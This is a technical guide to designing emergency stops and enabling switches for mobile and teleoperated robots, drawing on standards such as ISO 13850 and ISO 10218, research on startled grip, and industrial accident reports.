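A robot that stays upright without power has more options. The NimbRo avatar robot, built at the University of Bonn, has two arms on a wheeled base and weighs about 140 kg. *NimbRo wins ANA Avatar XPRIZE Immersive Telepresence Competition* (Lenz, Schwarz and colleagues, 2023) describes its two emergency stops. The wireless stop keeps the arms powered and holding their position but cuts power to the base, so a person can push the robot. The button on the robot cuts battery power and shuts down everything, including the sensors and the control computer.

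The wireless stop is therefore a category 2 stop for the arms and a category 0 stop for the base. Because the arms keep their power, the wireless stop would not satisfy ISO 13850 as the robot's only emergency stop. Letting the base roll freely is useful on the flat floors the team built the robot for. On a 5-degree ramp, however, gravity would pull the robot downhill with a force of about 120 newtons, and somebody would have to hold it.

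The arms also stop automatically after a hard collision, then restart and move gradually to the operator's current pose unless somebody has triggered the manual stop. Lenz and colleagues added the automatic restart because the competition did not allow the crew to intervene during a run. It would be a poor choice for a plant corridor, where the arm may have hit a person and the operator's hand may still be in the position that caused the collision.

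### A hold that lasted a minute

In *Humanoid robots for safety-critical electrical switching*, Liu, Hou and colleagues (2026) tested holding and retreating. An operator in a virtual-reality headset moved the arms of a Unitree G1 humanoid to work one of two neighbouring wall switches with a rigid tool. The system first built a model of the walls and switches from the robot's head camera. A software filter then checked the operator's command about 50 times a second and changed it as little as possible to keep the tool 5 cm from the wrong switch.

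If the filter found no permitted motion, the arm held still. If the operator kept pushing towards the wrong switch at the 5 cm boundary, the arm returned to its starting pose and waited for recalibration and an explicit command. The legs kept balancing throughout, which they could not have done if the power had been cut.

The operator did 12 rounds from two standing positions, each time working the chosen switch and then deliberately moving the tool towards the other one. The switching succeeded in 10 rounds. Both failures came when the operator changed the target to the other switch, and the operator blamed the limited reach of the tool on one arm. The robot retreated automatically in 11 rounds and never operated the wrong switch. Twelve rounds are too few to show that wrong-switch errors are rare, because even with a 20% chance of one in each round, there would be a 7% chance of seeing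 none.

The arm held still 158 times. In 148 cases the hold lasted at most two control cycles, or about 0.04 seconds, but the longest lasted 61 seconds. In that case, the tool had moved past the edge of the modelled switch, where the software could not calculate its limits. Because the arm stayed there, the calculation kept failing until the operator requested a return by hand. Liu and colleagues identify the lack of a timeout or automatic recovery as a weakness. The long hold did no harm in a laboratory with switches that were not live, but it could have harmed somebody if the arm had been pressing on them.

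At one standing position Liu and colleagues tried, the retreat did not visibly move the tool away because the starting pose was only 4.92 cm from the wrong switch, already inside the boundary. Moving the robot back by about 18.6 cm solved this but put the other switch out of reach. They also added a check that the starting pose is at least 10 cm clear. However, the filter does not check the arm's path during a retreat, and the model does not change once the trials begin, so neither would protect a technician who had stepped in behind the arm.

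The European Union's regulation is stricter about retreats that a person orders from a distance. It lets the person responsible for supervising autonomous mobile machinery move it remotely to a safe position only while that person can see its movement and working area, directly or indirectly, and its protective devices are working.

### Standards for robots that must balance

As of June 2026, ISO had not published a safety standard for industrial robots that must balance. According to ISO's proposal for one, the standard for driverless trucks excludes these robots, the ISO 10218 standards don't address the risks of moving around, and ISO 13482, for service robots, doesn't address industrial settings.

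ISO 25785-1 is meant to fill this gap. ISO says it covers industrial mobile robots, legged or wheeled, that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. It was a working draft in June 2025. Work on a European version began in January 2026, according to DIN's *prEN ISO 25785-1*, and by June ISO had begun consulting its committee on a draft. A second part, on integrating such robots into a workplace, is to follow.

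Many telerobots will fall outside the draft's scope. It excludes any robot whose travel speed and direction are solely under an operator's control, so it would not apply to a humanoid that someone steers by joystick, though it may apply if the same humanoid follows its own route. It also excludes undersea, military and space robots, and does not cover the hazards of underground, nuclear or explosive environments, where telerobots are often used.

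China has moved faster. Its first six national standards for humanoids take effect on 1 April 2027, and Beijing Daily's *从“各说各话”到“同尺可比”* (2026) reports that they recommend a top speed of 0.5 m/s near people. That limit shortens the stopping distance, but most of the other requirements in the article concern performance, such as how often a robot grasps an object successfully. Research has not filled the gap either. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that most concentrated on physical safety, with less attention to standards.

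Until ISO 25785-1 is final, the designer of a balancing robot has to justify how it stops case by case. Simulated falls are easy to run, but the evidence should also include tests that stop the real robot at random points in its stride, with a tether to catch it.

### Ending a shift without the red button

If the emergency stop is the easiest way to stop a robot, people will use it for routine stops such as lunch breaks. ISO 10218-2:2025 has separate clauses for an emergency stop, a protective stop (which a safety device such as a scanner can trigger) and a normal stop. IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots* explains that the normal stop is for occasions such as the end of a shift, and should work safely, for example without releasing the load unintentionally. It is also meant to reduce misuse of the emergency stop. The EU's Machinery Directive already required a control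 for normal stopping, and since September 2026 manufacturers who follow the new standard have been presumed to meet the directive's corresponding requirements.

For the inspection robot, a normal stop could take a minute. The robot finishes the stairs, puts down the valve cover at the operator's command, folds its arm, parks against the wall and switches off its motors. An emergency stop has to work within a fraction of a second, wherever the robot is. A single button for both jobs would be too slow in an emergency or too rough for daily use. Using the emergency stop every day would also wear the brakes, and colleagues who see somebody press the red button every noon may not look up in a real emergency.

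Gill-Lakhowal distinguishes withdrawing a robot's authorization from detecting a fault or hazard. If the inspection robot's permit to work in a corridor runs out while it is on the stairs, nobody is in danger yet, so the robot should normally get off the stairs before it stops.

### Freeing a trapped person

After a stop, the robot's locked brakes may keep a person trapped, so rescuers need a way to move the robot without restarting it. The 2011 edition of ISO 10218-1, the companion standard for the robot itself, already required that people be able to move an industrial robot's joints without drive power in an emergency.

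The order of actions matters at NimbRo's operator station because the operator, who wears hand exoskeletons attached to two powered arms, could be trapped too. After the software stop, the motors hold the arms still, and the crew can move them by hand while pressing "teach" buttons. Cutting the power instead locks every joint with mechanical brakes, and the crew may then need another way to release them.

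A rescue plan for the inspection robot could be:

1. Leave the emergency stop engaged and call the emergency services. Resetting it could send the arm back towards its last target.
2. Have one person stay with the trapped worker and support the arm and anything in its gripper.
3. Have another person release the joint brakes one at a time, starting with the joint that will open the gap. A released joint may fall under its own weight.
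4. If the arm will not move, move the whole robot. Two people can lift 60 kg, or release the track brakes and roll it back on a level floor. On stairs, they should secure it with a strap before releasing any track brake.
5. Use the motors only as a last resort, at the lowest speed, with the controls in the hands of somebody who can see the worker.

If the robot has been crushing a limb for more than a few minutes, releasing the limb can be dangerous, so the rescuers should ask the emergency services when to do it.

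The people who work in the corridor should practise rescuing a pinned person, using a dummy and with the robot's power off. NimbRo's 140 kg robot would be too heavy for two people to lift safely, so its crew would need to practise freeing the base. The drill should start without warning the operator and from where the workers normally are, because the brake-release tool may be locked up or too far away to reach in time.

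## Building the enabling switch

Once the designer knows how the inspection robot should stop, they need to give anyone working beside it a way to trigger that stop without thinking. An emergency stop button is not ideal, because a frightened person has to find it and press it. With an enabling switch, the person is already holding the control, and the robot stops when their grip changes.

### From the driver's cab to the teach pendant

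Railways needed such a control when drivers began to work alone. A steam locomotive also had a fireman, who could almost always stop the train if the driver fell ill. Electric trams and underground trains often had only one person at the controls, so builders added a handle or pedal that the driver had to hold down. If he collapsed and let go, the power went off and the brakes came on.

Robot programmers needed a similar device because they may have to stand within reach of the robot's arm to see what the tool is doing. They often teach an industrial robot its movements with a teach pendant, a handheld programming unit. According to *Industrial Robots and Robot System Safety*, a manual from the US workplace safety agency OSHA, studies in Sweden and Japan indicate that many robot accidents happen during programming, repair, testing and similar work rather than in normal operation. *Experimental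 Evaluation of Emergency Stop Buttons on Hand-Held Teach Pendants* (Collins, 1989) cites a Japanese survey in which 33% of robot injuries involved programming, and erroneous robot movements caused half of these.

The deadman's handle is designed for a driver who loses consciousness and lets go, but a programmer with a robot arm coming towards him is usually awake and startled, and may keep holding on.

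### Permission and command

Three controls feel much the same in the hand but behave differently:

| Control | Light hold | Letting go | Hard squeeze |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-position deadman's switch | The robot may move if commanded | The robot stops | The robot may keep moving |
| Three-position enabling switch | The robot may move if commanded | The robot stops | The robot stops |
| Hold-to-run button | The robot moves | The robot stops | The robot keeps moving |

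Of these, only the hold-to-run button commands a movement. Designers often combine it with an enabling switch. The machine-guard maker Axelent describes an on-screen button that works only while the person also presses an enabling button. Some handgrips in Banner Engineering's *Safety Enabling Device* range have an extra push-button that can be used for hold-to-run control or for moving the machine in small steps.

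A technician in the corridor could drive the inspection robot by squeezing a grip with the left hand while pushing the drive stick with the right. Neither action alone would move the robot. But while the technician is holding the grip, accidentally knocking the stick would still move it.

### Released, lightly held, squeezed

Epson's *Enable Switch* calls the three positions "home", "enabling" and "panic". The forces below are for a switch that engineers at the Japanese manufacturer IDEC described in 1998.

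1. **Released.** A spring keeps the contacts open, and the robot cannot move under manual control.
2. **Lightly held.** A press of about 3 newtons, roughly the weight of a large apple and a half, closes the contacts. The robot may now obey the stick.
3. **Squeezed.** At about 15 newtons the switch gives way and the contacts open again, which stops the robot.

The forces needed to operate the switch are a compromise. Teaching a robot can take a whole day, so the light hold has to be comfortable. People who concentrate on the task pay less attention to the switch, and their grip may slacken or tighten, according to Miyauchi, Fukui and colleagues in *Development and its application of Three-Position Enabling Switch considering Safety in Ergonomics*. If the squeezed position is too easy to reach, the robot will keep stopping needlessly. IDEC's next switch needed about 25 newtons to reach that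 position, which should reduce these stops but also makes a frightened person squeeze harder to stop the robot.

Once the finger pushes past the peak force, the resistance drops sharply. Fukui, Kamino and colleagues explain in *Development of Three-Position Enabling Switch Pursuing Safety Operation* that this drop makes the button travel all the way in, where a mechanism forces the contacts apart.

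As the hand relaxes, the button passes back through the middle position. Suppose the robot's arm has stopped 4 cm from the technician's chest, and the command that sent it there is still active. If the contacts closed again for 0.2 seconds as the hand relaxed, an arm moving at 250 mm/s could travel 5 cm and hit him. IEC 60204-1, as excerpted in a switch manual on ManualsLib, therefore rules out enabling motion on the return from the squeezed position. The technician has to let go completely and press again.

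Releasing an enabling switch doesn't always cut the power. Universal Robots' *3PE Teach Pendant Button Functions* describes robot arms that stop moving when the switch is released in manual mode, but keep their power on and their brakes released. This resembles a category 2 stop, so a technician should isolate the power before reaching into the mechanism.

### What startled people do with their hands

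The squeezed position exists because startled people may either let go or grip harder. IDEC's *What is a 3-position enabling switch?* says that nobody can predict which a person will do. A note in the American robot standard ANSI/RIA R15.06 says that "tests have shown" both reactions but does not identify the tests. According to Miyauchi and colleagues, the standard made three-position switches compulsory from June 2001.

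The most direct test is known only secondhand, from a private communication to Fukui and colleagues by Noboru Sugimoto of Japan's Research Institute of Industrial Safety. The experimenters told subjects that letting go of a button would stop a robot, but did not warn them that the robot would lunge. Each subject held the button down while the robot performed a demonstration. The robot then suddenly lunged at the subject, though the experimenters had made sure it could not make contact. One or two of the 20-odd subjects stiffened and kept pressing the button.

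With so few subjects, the true proportion could be below 1% or as high as 30%. A bigger problem is that the account omits how hard the one or two people pressed. The experiment shows that a two-position switch can fail with a conscious, instructed user. A three-position switch might have failed too, because someone who freezes while pressing with 10 newtons has neither let go nor reached the squeezed position.

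Fukui and colleagues expect more people to hold on after hours with a heavy pendant. That is plausible, but they did not test it.

Laboratory research on grip gives some indirect support, and suggests that the same hand may loosen and then tighten after an unexpected stimulus. Novembre, Pawar and colleagues (2018), in *Saliency Detection as a Reactive Process*, had 70 people pinch a force sensor steadily, at 1 to 2 newtons, with their eyes closed. In the first of four experiments, 18 of them received unexpected sounds and electrical pulses. Their grip first weakened, reaching its lowest force after about 0.1 seconds, and then strengthened, peaking at about 0.25 seconds. A further increase lasted until about 2 seconds after the stimulus.

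But the first dip was only about 7 millinewtons for the electrical pulses, less than 1% of the grip. Going from a light hold to a full squeeze on IDEC's first switch takes another 12 newtons, over a thousand times the size of that dip. The stimuli in the experiment were deliberately too mild to startle anyone, so it cannot show how a lunging robot would affect someone's grip.

Research on police officers is relevant to how a technician might grip an enabling switch during a stumble. Police1 reports that the researcher Heim found that losing one's balance or using other limbs can make the hand around a pistol contract. In one study, 25 people did 13 tasks with different limbs, and their grip on the weapon tightened significantly in 12 of the tasks. Heim also believed that a startle could have this effect, but nobody had tested that in a laboratory when Police1 published its article.

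An enabling switch saves the time it takes to reach for an emergency stop button. To measure that time, Collins had 12 men hold down a touch pad on a mock pendant while they watched an industrial robot. When the robot moved erratically, they released the pad and hit an emergency stop button. Moving the hand to the button took 0.11 to 0.17 seconds on average, depending on the button's size and position. At 250 mm/s, a robot travels only 3 to 4 cm in that time.

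Those men had practised 20 stops, knew what to expect and stood behind a barrier. A surprised worker would probably take longer to find the button and might not find it at all. Fukui and colleagues give this as the main reason for having an enabling switch. There is little evidence for the squeezed position, but it is cheap to add and addresses a failure that has occurred at least once. It may not protect everyone who freezes.

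### Two contacts that have to agree

An enabling switch with a single contact is dangerous if the contact welds shut, because the robot's controller will keep receiving the enabling signal even after the technician has put the pendant down. A full squeeze can force the contact open, but when the technician lets go, only a spring pulls on it, and the spring may be too weak to break the weld.

A second contact in its own circuit protects against this. A safety relay or safety controller compares the two:

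- If both are closed, the robot may move.
- If both are open, the robot stops.
- If one is open and the other closed, the robot stops and cannot restart until somebody has repaired the fault.

Suppose one contact welds shut while the technician is holding the switch. Both contacts are still closed, so the relay cannot detect the fault. When the technician lets go, the healthy contact opens and stops the robot. The relay then detects that the contacts disagree and blocks the next start. If a technician releases and presses the switch at the beginning of each shift, the relay can therefore detect the fault before anyone depends on the switch.

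Two contacts don't protect against everything. If they share a lever and the lever jams, both may stay closed, and they will agree perfectly.

ISO 10218-2:2025 gives the enabling function a default performance level of d, the second highest of five grades, according to IBF Solutions. The default for the emergency stop is c, one grade lower. Because the enabling switch often replaces a fence or a locked door, IDEC argues that it must be as reliable as the door interlock that the technician has bypassed to get in.

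IDEC also says that an industrial robot normally needs category 3, a circuit design in which a single fault does not disable the safety function. The previous edition of the standard required category 3 in almost all cases. The 2025 edition largely drops that requirement, and designers may also depart from the default performance level if they justify it with a more comprehensive risk assessment. Duplicate contacts are still the obvious way to protect against a welded contact.

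### At most 250 millimetres per second

An enabling switch protects a person better when the robot moves slowly. IBF Solutions' extract from ISO 10218-2:2025 lists reduced speed as a mandatory safety function, with a limit of 250 mm/s and a default performance level of d. A speed setting in ordinary software would not normally be enough, because a single software fault could both speed up the robot and disable the limit.

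ISO 10218-1:2025, the companion standard for the robot itself, has clauses on operating modes, speed monitoring and the enabling function, as the contents list in ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025) shows. According to ANSI's *ISO 10218-1:2025*, it sets requirements for both a reduced-speed and a high-speed manual mode, so a robot in manual mode can still move fast. People choose the mode with a selector that can be locked in each position, or with another method such as an access code.

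These rules are for industrial robots. The ISO standard *Robotics* (2025) excludes underwater, military and space robots, among others, and ANSI also counts tele-operated manipulators as non-industrial. ANSI says the safety principles can still be useful for such machines, and the speed limit is a good example.

With an alert operator, the inspection robot needed 1.5 metres to stop from 1 m/s. From 250 mm/s, it needs about 0.34 metres. The lower speed also reduces its kinetic energy from 30 joules to about 1.9. However, if the tracks and the arm both move forward at 250 mm/s, the gripper travels at 500 mm/s relative to the floor. The designer should therefore limit the speed, relative to the floor, of whichever part could hit somebody.

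### The man who bumped his controls

The Washington State Department of Labor & Industries' *Workers Severely Injured Using Demolition Robots* describes an accident that a suitable enabling switch would probably have prevented. An operator was dismantling a ventilation system with a remote-controlled demolition machine. The controller he wore at his waist was wired to the machine.

After repositioning the machine, he had to move its power cable before he could lower an outrigger, one of the legs that steady it. As he reached for the cable, the controller knocked against the machine's body. Emergency stop mode was off, so the knock made the machine move, and its outrigger trapped him against a wall. He struggled to get free and then passed out.

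A coworker found him slumped over the machine and tried the remote control, but the machine would not move. Other workers cut its power and tried to push it away with a small loader. They freed him after several attempts. His chest was severely crushed, and he was off work for several months. He was reportedly experienced with these machines and usually had a partner, but was alone that day.

The account, which rests on preliminary data, does not say which control he bumped or whether the controller had an enabling switch. Several arrangements would have given different results:

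- **A hold-to-run stick alone** would not have helped, because the machine's body could push the stick as easily as a hand could.
- **A two-position enabling switch on the front of the controller** might have failed too, since one bump could press both the switch and the stick.
- **A two-position switch inside a handgrip** would probably have prevented the accident. He was reaching for a cable, so he would have had to let go of the grip, and the bump would have moved the stick without moving the machine.
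- **A three-position grip** would have done the same. It might also have stopped the machine if the controller had become trapped between his body and the outrigger, provided that the pressure pushed the switch past its middle position.

Where the switch is placed therefore matters more here than how many positions it has. The best design is a grip that closes only when the operator's fingers wrap around it, placed on the opposite side of the controller from the sticks. The controller should also ignore any stick that is already off centre when the operator closes the grip. Otherwise a jammed stick would move the machine immediately.

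An enabling switch would not have made it safe to stand there. The Washington State Department of Labor & Industries recommends staying outside the risk zone until the machine is in emergency stop mode or has no power. It also suggests a spotter, who could have seen where he was standing.

The same alert describes a second accident, in which an enabling switch would probably have made no difference. Another operator was pressing a demolition machine's breaker into concrete when the front outrigger lifted. The machine shifted forward and the outrigger came down on his foot. He was deliberately operating the machine, so he would have been holding the switch. He then used the remote control to lift the outrigger off his foot, which he could not have done if the machine had locked itself.

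### Grip without attention

A held switch shows only that something is pressing it. On 31 January 2003, a train derailed near Waterfall, south of Sydney, killing seven people. The official inquiry found that the driver had suffered a sudden cardiac arrest, according to an extract on Research Data Australia. The weight of his legs kept the train's deadman's pedal in position, so the emergency brakes never came on.

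Some locomotives have a three-position pedal, which also applies the brakes if the driver presses it too far. This makes an accidental hold less likely, but an unconscious driver's leg could still rest on the pedal with the right force.

Railways also use vigilance devices. A light or buzzer prompts the driver every minute or so, and the train brakes if he does not respond, for example by releasing the pedal and pressing it again. This would detect a driver who has collapsed, but the inspection robot would travel 60 metres between prompts at 1 m/s, and 15 metres even at 250 mm/s. The designer could shorten the interval to five seconds, but the operator would then spend much of her time answering prompts, perhaps without looking at the corridor.

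Sugimoto and Ikeda (1987) had considered this problem in *Construction of Man-machine Interlocking System for Remote Control Robots*. They proposed that where no fail-safe sensor could confirm that people were clear of the robot, a person should watch the area and hold down a button for as long as it was clear. If the watcher left, the robot would stop. They compared the watcher's eyes to a sensor and the brain to a logic gate, but acknowledged that people, unlike the sensors they wanted, are not fail-safe. Constant watching is also mentally and physically demanding.

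One design used a soft, air-powered arm to make the robot less dangerous when the operator made a mistake. The arm stiffened only when the operator covered a hole in a rubber grip with a thumb and squeezed. A tighter squeeze made it stiffer, up to a limit. Letting go made the arm soft again, but an operator who clenched in fright could have kept it stiff. The three-position switch is meant to handle that reaction.

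Holding an enabling switch can also tire the hand. Fukui and colleagues used a long button so that several fingers could share the work. Miyauchi and colleagues preferred a whole-hand squeeze grip to one with a thumb button, partly because it is less tiring. Oishi, Nakano and colleagues, in *Pursuing safety, ANSHIN, and well-being in robot teaching using tablet computers*, report that the weight of handheld units is a concern as people use larger screens for teaching, and that the easiest shape to operate varies from person to person.

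A tired worker has a reason to disable the switch. According to a datasheet on MISUMI, some versions of one enabling handgrip can detect whether a human hand is holding it, and the machine moves only if one is. The manufacturer evidently expects some users to defeat the switch, though this does not show how many do. Similar detection would not have helped at Waterfall, even if the pedal had been able to recognise a human leg.

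Supervisors and managers should treat a disabled switch as evidence about the job as well as the worker. If a technician has to hold a grip for six hours to watch a robot that stops by itself, the strain may outweigh the added safety. Shorter sessions, a lighter pendant or a second person may help more than a warning.

### When a remote operator needs one

The inspection robot can't hit an operator in the next room, so she has less reason to freeze in fright. She may still faint, walk away or lean on the stick. Whether she needs an enabling switch depends on what she is doing:

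| Situation | Suitable arrangement |
|---|---|
| A technician steers the robot from beside it | Three-position switch, with reduced speed |
| The operator steers from another room | Enabling switch in the grip of the drive stick; a two-position one may be enough |
| The robot follows its own route past people | On-board monitor and emergency stop; a held switch adds little |
| A stop attendant watches a blind corner | Held switch if the robot must stop when the attendant leaves |
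| Two technicians work within reach of the arm | One three-position switch each |

Universal Robots follows a similar division. Its three-position switch works only in manual mode, and the arm does not need it in automatic mode.

Miyauchi and colleagues cite the American standard, which requires every additional person in the area to have and use an enabling device. The robot should move only while both technicians are holding their switches. If one switch were enough, the other technician could let go in alarm and the arm would keep moving.

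The stop attendant's held switch follows Sugimoto and Ikeda's proposal. Holding it through a long shift would be tiring, so two attendants could take turns every half hour, with the robot stopped during each handover.

If the operator's switch is in another room, the enabling signal also has to travel over a link. The robot must treat a lost signal as a released switch, rather than keep acting on the last message it received.

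### Testing the switch

The test should cover the switch, the robot and the people who will use it. For the inspection robot, a technician could do the following on a level floor, with nobody in front of the robot:

1. Hold the switch lightly without touching the stick. The robot should stay still.
2. Push the stick without holding the switch. The robot should again stay still.
3. Drive at the highest permitted manual speed and let go of the switch. Measure how far the robot travels, and repeat this ten times, because the longest distance matters more than the average.
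4. Drive again and squeeze hard. The robot should stop within the same distance.
5. Relax the hand slowly to the middle position while still pushing the stick. The robot should not move until the technician has released the switch completely and pressed it again.
6. Simulate a fault in each contact in turn, with the robot's tracks off the floor. The robot should stop or refuse to start, and should not recover until somebody has cleared the fault.
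7. Knock the controller against a padded wall from several directions, as if reaching for a cable. No single knock should move the robot.

The people who will use the switch should then repeat steps 3 and 4 in their usual gloves, at the beginning and end of a normal session. Someone with small hands may be unable to reach the squeezed position, and someone with strong hands may reach it by accident. If the robot stops without reason several times an hour, the designer should change the grip before users start working around the switch.

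A surprise test would be more realistic, but volunteers would need to agree beforehand to being startled at some point. The tester could have the robot move unexpectedly behind a transparent barrier while a volunteer holds the switch, and record the force on the switch and whether the robot stopped. Even 30 volunteers would be more than Sugimoto's experiment had. The tester could tell from the force readings whether people who fail to let go squeeze hard enough to stop the robot.

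## Building the emergency stop circuit

An enabling switch helps only while somebody is holding it. When the inspection robot follows its own route, the maintenance workers it passes aren't holding one, so they need an emergency stop button. The button is simple, and most of the design work goes into making sure that pressing it still stops the robot after a contact, a wire or a computer has failed.

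### One press, from the button to the brakes

Suppose the robot has a red button at each end of its body and a worker hits the rear one. Current has been flowing through that button for as long as the robot has been running. The press then works through the circuit in this order:

1. **The contacts open.** The plunger pushes two pairs of contacts apart through rigid parts. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2006), the second edition of the emergency stop standard ISO 13850, calls this "direct opening action" because it doesn't depend on a spring. If a contact has stuck lightly, the force of the hand can break it free.
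2. **Two channels lose their current.** Each pair of contacts has its own wires to a safety relay, as in the enabling switch.
3. **The safety relay switches off.** It opens two output contacts of its own. On a robot with many buttons and scanners, a safety controller, a small computer built for the purpose, can do the same job.
4. **The motors lose their torque.** Many motor drives have an input called "safe torque off". Without a signal there, the drive cannot produce the current pattern that turns the motor. Parts of the drive may still be live, so an electrician can't treat it as isolated.
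5. **The brakes close.** An electromagnet has been holding each brake open against a spring. Without current, the spring clamps the brake.

The robot can move only while current flows through the circuit, so a cut cable or a loose plug stops it just as pressing the button does. *Functional safety of machine controls* (Hauke, Schaefer and colleagues, 2019), a guide from the German statutory accident insurers, lists this "de-energization principle" among the ways to control failures. However, a bad plug will sometimes stop the robot when there is no emergency.

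Pressing the emergency stop button should not switch off everything. ISO notes that equipment such as magnetic chucks may have to keep working. If the inspection robot's gripper held a valve cover by magnet or suction, it would need a power supply that the button does not cut. The camera should also stay on so the operator can see what has happened.

In a category 1 stop, the relay delays steps 4 and 5 while the motors slow the robot, and the order of those two steps matters on stairs. If the relay cuts the torque first and the brakes take 0.1 seconds to clamp, nothing holds the robot during that time. A robot descending the 35-degree stairs at 0.2 m/s could reach 0.76 m/s, with about 17 joules of kinetic energy, more than twice the 8 joules needed to tip it over when the brakes lock. Gearbox friction would help, but a better design closes the brakes while the motors are still holding the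 robot. With the inspection robot's 0.5-second timer, the relay could cut the brake current at 0.4 seconds, when the motors should have stopped the robot, and the torque at 0.5 seconds.

This also affects which parts the designer has to assess. Hauke and colleagues explain that the safety-related part of a control system normally ends at the components that switch the power, which excludes the motors. When an outside force such as gravity can move the machine, the parts that resist that force also have to meet the safety requirements. The assessment of a stair-climbing robot therefore has to include its brakes.

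### Latching, and what happens on release

ISO made mechanical latching compulsory in the 2006 edition, so the button stays down until somebody twists or pulls it out. If it sprang back by itself, a slap lasting 0.2 seconds would interrupt the current for only 0.2 seconds. The button must still be able to send the stop if the latch breaks.

Releasing the button must not restart the robot. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2015), the current edition of ISO 13850, requires the stop to remain in force until somebody deliberately resets it. The reset may permit a restart but must not cause one. The person who releases the button often doesn't know what has happened since the press. The operator in the next room may still be pushing the drive stick, the stored program may be ready to continue to the next gauge, and another worker may have knelt to pull a rag out of the tracks.

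To restart the inspection robot safely, someone first checks the robot and the corridor, then releases the emergency stop button and presses a separate reset button on the relay. The relay should reset only when that person lets go of the reset button, so that a button taped down can't reset it. The operator then gives a new command to drive. The controller should discard any command it received before or during the stop, and ignore the stick until she has centred it.

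Two people may press two buttons for different reasons. Under the 2006 edition, the machine must stay stopped until somebody has reset each pressed button at its own location, so a person has to walk to where the trouble was.

A latched button does not protect a technician working on the tracks, because a colleague can easily untwist it. ISO does not count an emergency stop as a way of preventing unexpected start-up. The technician should disconnect the battery and lock the disconnector open.

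### What one fault does

The enabling switch has a second contact so that the relay can compare the two and detect when the first has welded shut. The emergency stop uses the same comparison, but its circuit can also fail in other places.

| Fault | One channel | Two channels and a safety relay |
|---|---|---|
| A contact in the button stays closed | A press does nothing | The other channel stops the robot, and the relay blocks the next start |
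| A wire to the button breaks | The robot stops | The robot stops |
| A crushed cable bridges one contact | A press does nothing | The other channel stops the robot, and the relay blocks the next start |
| An output contact of the relay welds shut | The motors keep their torque | The second output stops the robot, and the relay refuses to restart |
| The contacts come off the back of the button | A press does nothing | A press does nothing |

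The single-channel circuit can fail without warning. The robot still drives normally when the button doesn't work, so the fault may go unnoticed until someone needs to stop the robot in an emergency.

The relay uses mechanically linked contacts to detect a welded output, a measure Hauke and colleagues also list. A rigid link joins each output contact to a small monitoring contact. If the output contact stays closed, the monitoring contact can't close, and the relay won't start without the monitoring contact's signal.

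The last fault in the table disables both channels because both pairs of contacts sit on the same plunger. Vibration or a careless repair can loosen the contact blocks. Some manufacturers sell blocks whose contacts open automatically if the block comes off, so the fault causes a nuisance stop instead of a dangerous failure.

Another weakness is that when several buttons share one relay, pressing one button can clear a fault detected in another. Designers often wire the buttons in series, so that pressing any of them interrupts both channels. Suppose one contact of the front button has welded shut. When somebody presses that button, its other contact stops the robot and the relay blocks the restart. If a technician then presses the rear button, which works properly, both channels open together, and the relay detects no fault and allows a restart with the faulty contact still in place. If the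 front button's second contact then fails too, pressing that button will do nothing. Giving each button its own pair of inputs avoids this.

### One in a million, or fifty

Two channels greatly reduce the chance of a dead button, but by less than a simple multiplication suggests. Imagine a million identical robots on the day before their next test, each of whose channels has a 1 in 1,000 chance of having failed. About 1,000 robots have lost their first channel. If the channels fail independently, only one in 1,000 of those has also lost the second, which leaves a single robot with a dead button:

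0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000001

Suppose 5% of failures disable both channels at once. Of the 1,000 robots that have lost their first channel, 50 have lost the second to the same cause. Independent failures of the second channel add slightly less than one more, so about 51 robots in a million have lost both.

If better contacts made each channel ten times as reliable, independent double failures would fall a hundredfold, but shared failures would fall only tenfold, from 50 to 5 in a million. Designers therefore look for causes of failure that both channels share. Separate cable routes help, because a crushed cable then damages only one channel. In an example from Hauke and colleagues, a voltage surge in the power supply could disable both of the ordinary industrial controllers in a two-channel system. They say that using different kinds of parts generally helps a great deal, though even these may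 not survive a surge.

Performance levels measure something slightly different, the average probability per hour that a safety function fails dangerously. Hauke and colleagues give these ranges for the three highest levels in the 2015 edition of ISO 13849-1:

| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour | Roughly one failure in |
|---|---|---|
| c | 1 to 3 in a million | 40 to 110 years |
| d | 0.1 to 1 in a million | 110 to 1,100 years |
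| e | 0.01 to 0.1 in a million | 1,100 to 11,000 years |

To compare the example with these levels, the designer needs to know how long failures could build up between tests. If the tests are 1,000 running hours apart, or about six weeks of continuous use, one channel fails at a rate of 1 in a million per hour, on the border between levels c and d. With two channels and 5% shared failures, the rate drops to about 0.05 in a million per hour, within level e. If 20% of failures were shared, the same parts would have a rate of about 0.2 in a million per hour, within level d.

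The spans of years seem excessive for one robot but less so for a fleet. At the weak end of level d, if 1,000 robots ran around the clock, about nine a year would end up with an emergency stop that doesn't work, compared with about one a year at the weak end of level e.

The right number does not earn the level by itself. ISO 13849-1 also covers software and systematic failures, which come from mistakes in design, wiring or use and do not go away when the parts become more reliable. If an electrician connects the desk button to the robot in the other corridor, both channels can work perfectly and stop the wrong machine. (CEN-CENELEC's *A new edition of EN ISO 13849-1:2023* (2023) announced the current edition of the standard, so an assessor should check a new design against that one.)

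ISO 10218-2 sets a default performance level of only c for the emergency stop, which a good single channel might reach. A second channel is still worth having on the inspection robot, because it requires only a few more contacts and wires and lets the relay detect most faults the first time somebody presses the button.

### Where the buttons go and what they stop

In the 2006 edition, ISO asked for a button at each operator's station, unless the risk assessment showed it was unnecessary, and anywhere else the assessment showed one was needed. People must be able to reach the button easily and press it without danger. It is red, on a yellow background where practicable. A collar around the button can prevent accidental presses but must not make it harder to reach.

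The buttons on the inspection robot's body are the easiest for a worker beside it to find, since they travel with the robot. There is one at each end so that a worker in front of a moving robot does not have to lean over its arm to stop it. Someone with an ankle under a track may be unable to reach either. Buttons on the corridor wall and the operator's desk would help a bystander, but their signals have to cross a radio or network link. In a long gallery, a rope along the wall can replace a row of buttons. It must work whichever way a person pulls it, and the design must account for the rope breaking or coming loose.

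ISO uses "span of control" for the machinery that an emergency stop button stops. The span normally covers a whole machine, but it may cover a section of one or a group of machines if that suits the hazards better. For example, if the inspection robot is steadying a valve cover that hangs from a hoist, a button that stopped only the robot would leave the hoist pulling on the robot's gripper, so both should stop together.

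If the operator with two robots in two corridors has a separate desk button for each, she has to choose between them while somebody is in danger. ISO requires a design in which nobody has to think about the consequences before pressing, which favours one button that stops both robots. The robot that did not need to stop then loses a few minutes of work, and it should be able to stop safely wherever it is. If stopping it could hurt somebody, separate buttons may be justified. Each button then has to show which robot it stops, preferably by its position or a picture, since a frightened person will not read a label.

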